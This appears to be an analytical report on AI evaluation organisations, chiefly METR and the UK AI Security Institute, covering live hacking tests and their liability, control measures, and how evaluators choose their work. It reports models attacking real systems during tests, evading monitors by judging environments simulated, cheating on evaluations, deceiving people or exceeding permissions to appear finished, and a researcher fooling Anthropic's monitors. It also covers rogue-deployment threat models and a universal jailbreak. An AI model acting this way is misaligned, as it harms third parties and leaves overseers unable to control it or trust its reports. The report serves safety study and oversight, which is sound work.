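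Testers may not have to give up the classifiers completely either. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the company's production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face attack. Testers could leave an agent free to attack inside the range and apply these filters only to what it does outside. But they shouldn't rely on monitors that judge an agent mainly by its reasoning. One such monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

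### Pauses and new requirements

Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July. It also paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks.

Anthropic had probably resumed external tests by 31 August. Reuters reported that day that the company had resumed them after a pause of several weeks, and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* agrees, although Gizmodo said that the company's post gave no date for lifting the external pause. A developer that finishes a model during such a pause has to delay the release or release the model without an outside hacking test.

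Anthropic now requires contractors to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, approves internet access, handles credentials and decides when to stop a run. Irregular was preparing a white paper on running hacking tests securely.

UK AISI's changes are the easiest for other evaluators to copy. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. The institute is also adding finer controls on connections, live monitoring that can block an agent, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It had reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations a week before it discovered the incident. It admits that it was too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved.

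On 1 October, UK AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. On 12 October, it set out the technical practices it considers most urgent for AI developers. UK AISI isn't a regulator, so developers don't have to follow them. On 23 October, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 attempted the supply-chain attack.

All these precautions need engineers, who are already scarce. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. Gizmodo dates the start of the move to early April, before the company knew about any of the incidents, so the number doesn't measure how much work the incidents caused. Few nonprofits could spare even 15 people for security work.

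### Choosing between a live test and a simulation

The earlier worked example can also show when a live test is worth the risk, again with invented numbers. Suppose a live hacking test detects 80% of dangerous models, a simulated test detects 60%, and both wrongly flag 10% of safe models. With the same losses as before, the live test is worth 4.6 per model and the simulated test is worth 3.

If each model needs 122 live runs, and each run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss of 20, the expected harm is about 2.4. This reduces the value of the live test to 2.2, so the team should choose the simulation. The live test is better only if the chance of such a loss is below about one in 1,500 per run. Better containment could lower the chance enough, but the team would also have to subtract the cost of containment.

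When a test can cause harm while it runs, each run adds to the risk, whereas the harm from publishing a test depends little on how often anyone runs it. The usual advice on elicitation is to allow larger budgets and more attempts, which bring out more of a model's ability but also give it more opportunities to do damage. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it attacked the real company. Testers who raise the budget should also give the agent a working way to give up, which the early version of Opus 4.6 didn't have.

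The purpose of the test also matters. UK AISI's incident happened while it was comparing two cyber ranges, not deciding whether a particular model was safe to release. Research on methods can be valuable, but a team can often do it with weaker models or a closed network. It makes sense to save the strongest models and live connections for tests whose results could change an important decision.

### Who is liable

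A victim can't sue a model, and more than one organisation may be responsible for what it did. In Irregular's tests, the developer supplied a model without its usual safeguards and the contractor supplied an environment with an open connection. Each could argue that the other's mistake caused the damage. UK AISI, a public body, chose to allow internet access in its test, but the developers had trained the models that misused it.

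The developer is best placed to change how the model behaves and is usually better able to pay for damage. The evaluator controls the environment and can stop the test. Contracts could reasonably divide responsibility the same way, with the developer covering harm from behaviour it failed to disclose and the evaluator covering harm from its own configuration errors. The incidents at Irregular show how hard it could be to tell these causes apart, so the contract should also specify who pays the victim while the parties dispute responsibility.

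A small nonprofit might not survive a large claim for damages. Even if its staff could run live hacking tests well, the nonprofit has good reason to leave them to others unless the developer or an insurer agrees to cover that risk.

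## What evaluation organisations have chosen to work on

An evaluation organisation may leave a kind of test to others for many reasons besides liability. METR is the most useful organisation to study because it has changed direction several times since 2023 and has usually published its reasons.

### METR's projects from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 METR tested whether agents could acquire resources and copy themselves, and proposed policies for what developers should do if agents could do this. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (October 2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and use them to monitor AI systems. About $17 million of this was for METR, which gave it the money to grow.

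METR introduced its time-horizon measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks because their tasks are often artificial and are often selected because current models do poorly on them compared with people. Scores on such benchmarks are of little use for measuring the long-term trend in capabilities. Many developers had also promised to base their safeguards on measured capabilities, so they needed a way to track and forecast them. METR found that the length of the tasks agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years.

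METR's other big project that year was a randomised trial of AI tools for programmers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in their own open-source projects, with or without AI. METR reported that the tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. METR ran the trial because it wanted early warning that AI was speeding up AI research, which it called "a top priority".

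METR then began a larger trial with around 40 developers, but by February 2026 it considered the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, and others held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to do them without it. The missing tasks were probably the ones AI helped with most, so the raw data understated its effect. Many developers also ran agents on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

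METR (2026) planned to try shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and to study existing data on AI use in software development. By then its time-horizon tasks were also nearly too easy for the best models. METR was replacing both measurements because better AI had made their results less informative.

### From single models to whole companies

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why METR wanted to look beyond tests at release. A powerful AI model can cause harm before its developer releases it. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could sabotage research in pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Testing just before release suits products such as cars, whose main danger is to the customer.

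Training a model is also harder to undo than releasing it. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop using it internally, but someone can steal the weights as long as they exist. METR therefore recommended testing models before wide internal use, forecasting their abilities before training, and improving security and monitoring. It still considered testing before release necessary, but thought these other measures were much more neglected.

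In August 2025 METR tried a broader assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, asking OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" as well as testing the model. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading. METR later said this work had inspired it to assess risk across the industry.

By November 2025 METR had organised its work into three main areas, and said that each could make good use of about $5 million in 2026:

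- Risk assessment. METR would regularly assess whether the leading AI companies together posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of their systems.
- Capabilities. It would measure and predict the abilities that could lead to a loss of control, including automated AI research, and study how benchmark scores relate to real work.
- Monitoring. It would study how well one AI model can catch another misbehaving, and look for rules that predict this from the strength of the two models.

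Early results on monitoring were encouraging but fragile. When METR asked models to hide what they were working on from a monitor, the models nearly always described their plan in their reasoning, where the monitor could read it. METR also found that a small model could learn to fool a monitor based on a much larger one if its training specifically rewarded this.

Advising companies on their safety policies was central to METR's work in 2023, but later became one of its "opportunistic projects". METR didn't explain the change. One likely reason is that many companies had adopted such policies, so more advice would have made less difference.

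### What the Frontier Risk Report found

METR carried out its first assessment covering several companies between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR examined whether the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure, and another was to work out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

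When METR examined agents' motives, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

The agents' opportunities depended on how well the companies monitored them. The best models still needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so a monitor that read their reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitors had caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to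 do what the researcher did.

METR thought that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but not keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected that within months rogue deployments would become substantially harder to stop, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

METR used real incidents as evidence, which it collected from companies' published and private reports and from cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to benchmarks of how models tend to behave and to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. METR didn't explain why in its summary, but a few months earlier it had pointed out that models typically detect when they are being tested and can behave better as a result. Real incidents avoid the problem of staged scenarios, but they include only misbehaviour that someone noticed and disclosed.

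The attack on Hugging Face that July supports METR's decision to assess companies. An internal research model was mainly responsible, so even a perfect test of OpenAI's public releases could have missed the danger. The assessment didn't prevent the attack, though, and METR still tests individual models. It published pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

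### What METR did with more money

METR planned to use the roughly $71 million it announced in August 2026 to study autonomous capabilities, track recursive self-improvement, evaluate monitoring systems, assess risks and investigate incidents, among other projects. It had previously said its three main areas could use about $15 million in 2026. The new total is nearly five times that, though METR may spend it over several years.

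Incidents became a separate subject of study after the Hugging Face attack, which METR's staff helped to investigate. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR published the questions that an outside investigation of such behaviour should answer. By October, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for ways around OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses.

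METR also reviewed developers' risk reports. It published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, all of them on reports by Anthropic. In the first, METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 the following March.

The May 2026 review shows what a reviewer can add even when it agrees with the developer. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also cited its own research on how badly people answer such surveys. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.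 Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

METR finished two more reviews in the autumn. One covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report, and the other covered the report's section on automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the section on automated research "overall understates the level of acceleration".

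METR published its most detailed findings on Anthropic's research speed in a separate study, also in November. Mowshowitz quotes its estimate that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause, and thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the current speed-up. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the estimate might be too high, because the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, or because Anthropic might have underestimated its earlier progress.

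### The UK institute and more specialised groups

The UK AI Security Institute works on a wider range of dangers than METR. When the British government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, and not on freedom of speech. Its hacking tests fit that description, and its grants support research on safeguards and alignment. In October 2026, after its own agents misbehaved in a test, it published security advice for AI developers.

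The institute also tests whether safeguards work, which matters more once a model has the dangerous ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes its work on a model that could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Experts at the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute didn't have what it needed to check the final version properly before the release.

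SecureBio has kept to biology and Apollo Research to deception, and neither tries to cover every danger.

In 2023, Epoch AI studied the causes of AI progress and its effects on economic growth, and maintained a database of notable machine-learning models. Its *2023 Impact Report* records that the organisation raised over $7 million that year and planned to continue this research, diversify its funding and build relationships with governments. By 2026 it was also building tests, including a hard software test with METR called MirrorCode. Epoch AI can use MirrorCode to measure AI progress, and METR can use it to assess danger.

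### Who should build which test

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, suggest a way of dividing up this work. Robert Trager co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University. The memo compares four ways to develop an evaluation:

1. A government institute builds it. The institute can use classified information and is independent of the companies, but the work is expensive and does little to help other evaluators develop.
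2. The institute builds it with contractors. This brings in rare expertise, but coordinating the work takes time and money.
3. An outside group builds it with a grant. The group can experiment more freely, but the government has less control over quality. Companies can also fund such groups, which may make the groups reluctant to criticise them.
4. An AI company builds it. The company has the expertise and can do the work cheaply, but it has an interest in a favourable result.

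The memo mentions nine criteria for choosing between these but describes eight. Four concern the risk: the expertise it requires, the sensitivity of the information, how urgent the test is, and whether the test's developer has good reason to want to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: the model access it requires, its cost, the technical skills involved, and how easily someone else could check that the test works. The memo's examples also cover how uncertain the threat is and how standardised the tests are.

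Decision-makers first work out which organisations can build the test. Among those, they look for the fastest one that is independent enough for the size of the risk. If a capable organisation has a conflict of interest, they ask whether a public body could tell if its test didn't work.

The memo's examples are about biology and cyberattacks, but the same procedure works for autonomy. The table applies the procedure to a laboratory trial of novices, like the one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and to a new set of month-long software tasks for agents.

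| | Laboratory trial of novices | Month-long tasks for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Biologists who can run a laboratory trial | Software and machine-learning engineers |
| Sensitive information | Little, if the virus is harmless | The tasks, which developers must not train on |
| Model access | Versions without biology filters | Public models for writing the tasks, internal ones for checking their difficulty |
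| Cost | $1.9 million for the 2025 trial | Probably several researcher-years |
| Urgency | Moderate, since leading developers already have strong safeguards | High, since the best agents have nearly exhausted the existing tasks |
| Ease of checking | Low, because repeating the trial takes months | Higher, because a second group can rerun the tasks |
| Best choice | An independent biology group | METR or a government institute, with access to internal models |

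For the biology trial, Thurnherr and colleagues reach a similar answer. They recommend that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require companies to build tests that others can check. But they assumed such a study would be fairly cheap because it needs no long technical development. The actual trial took four people's full attention for more than a year, so fewer groups can run one than the memo implies.

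A small change to the question can also change who should build the test. If the test were about detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, it might need classified information and deep access to the model. In that case, the memo recommends that governments build it themselves.

Several of the memo's authors work for organisations that might benefit from its advice, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and the UK institute. This is a reason to check the memo's conclusions about funding outside groups, but its advice to match tests to skills and access doesn't depend on who receives the money.

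A more important weakness of the procedure is that it considers one test at a time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that METR would produce 10 units of value by building an autonomy test or 6 by building a biology test, while SecureBio would produce 1 with the autonomy test or 5 with the biology test. METR is better at both, so a funder who looked only at the biology test would give it to METR. But if SecureBio then had to build the autonomy test, the two would produce only 7 units in total, compared with 15 if each worked on its own speciality.

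The economic principle of comparative advantage implies that an organisation should take the project that requires it to give up the least valuable other work, even if it could do another project better than anyone else. This may be one reason METR leaves most biology tests to others, although it employs Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial.

### What influenced the choices

METR's stated reasons are often ones that would belong in an expected-value estimate. It replaced measurements that had become less informative, and moved towards dangers that tests at release would miss and that few others were working on. In November 2025 METR also said that each of its main areas would feed directly into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. But in its progress reports METR doesn't estimate how likely a company or government is to act on the results, or compare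 the expected value of one project with another's. Its choices are consistent with an expected-value estimate, but they don't show that METR made one.

Skills and past work probably mattered at least as much. METR says its research has historically focused on what agents can do on a computer, and most of its later projects build on that experience. Its programmer trial made it a better critic of Anthropic's staff survey, and its monitoring research used tasks it had already written. In 2025 it hired Tom Cunningham, an economist from OpenAI, for its capabilities work, and this helps it study how AI affects the pace of research. A new organisation might choose differently, but METR would lose much of the benefit of its past work by switching to biology.

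Funding has probably affected how much work METR does more than which subjects it chooses. METR says independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the most promising research, and its move from capability tests into monitoring and company assessments is consistent with that. However, people who worry about losing control of AI are more likely to give money to METR. If donors and staff already agree on what matters, an outsider can't tell whether the money influenced METR's choice of subjects.

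METR also depends on free use of the companies' models, which may matter more as testing gets more expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are struggling with the pace of AI development and soaring computing costs. Even if METR refuses a company's money, it might be able to afford some projects only if the company provides the computing.

Access and requests from developers seem to most strongly influence which companies METR studies. An Anthropic employee initiated the exercise in which a METR researcher tested the company's monitors. Anthropic also started the process that led METR to study Anthropic's research speed, according to Sam McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. The invitation helped determine when METR did the study and whose data it used, but not the subject, because METR had named the acceleration of AI research a top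 priority the year before.

The same influence may explain why all five of METR's reviews of risk reports are about Anthropic. Anthropic publishes detailed reports and gives METR material to check them against. A company that publishes less gives a reviewer less to assess, even if its risks are greater. METR's reasons for assessing companies apply equally to those that don't invite it to review them.

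Thurnherr and colleagues propose that government institutes negotiate access to models on behalf of outside evaluators. METR could then ask to study the company where it expected to learn the most, and a company that didn't want to give access would have to turn down a government.
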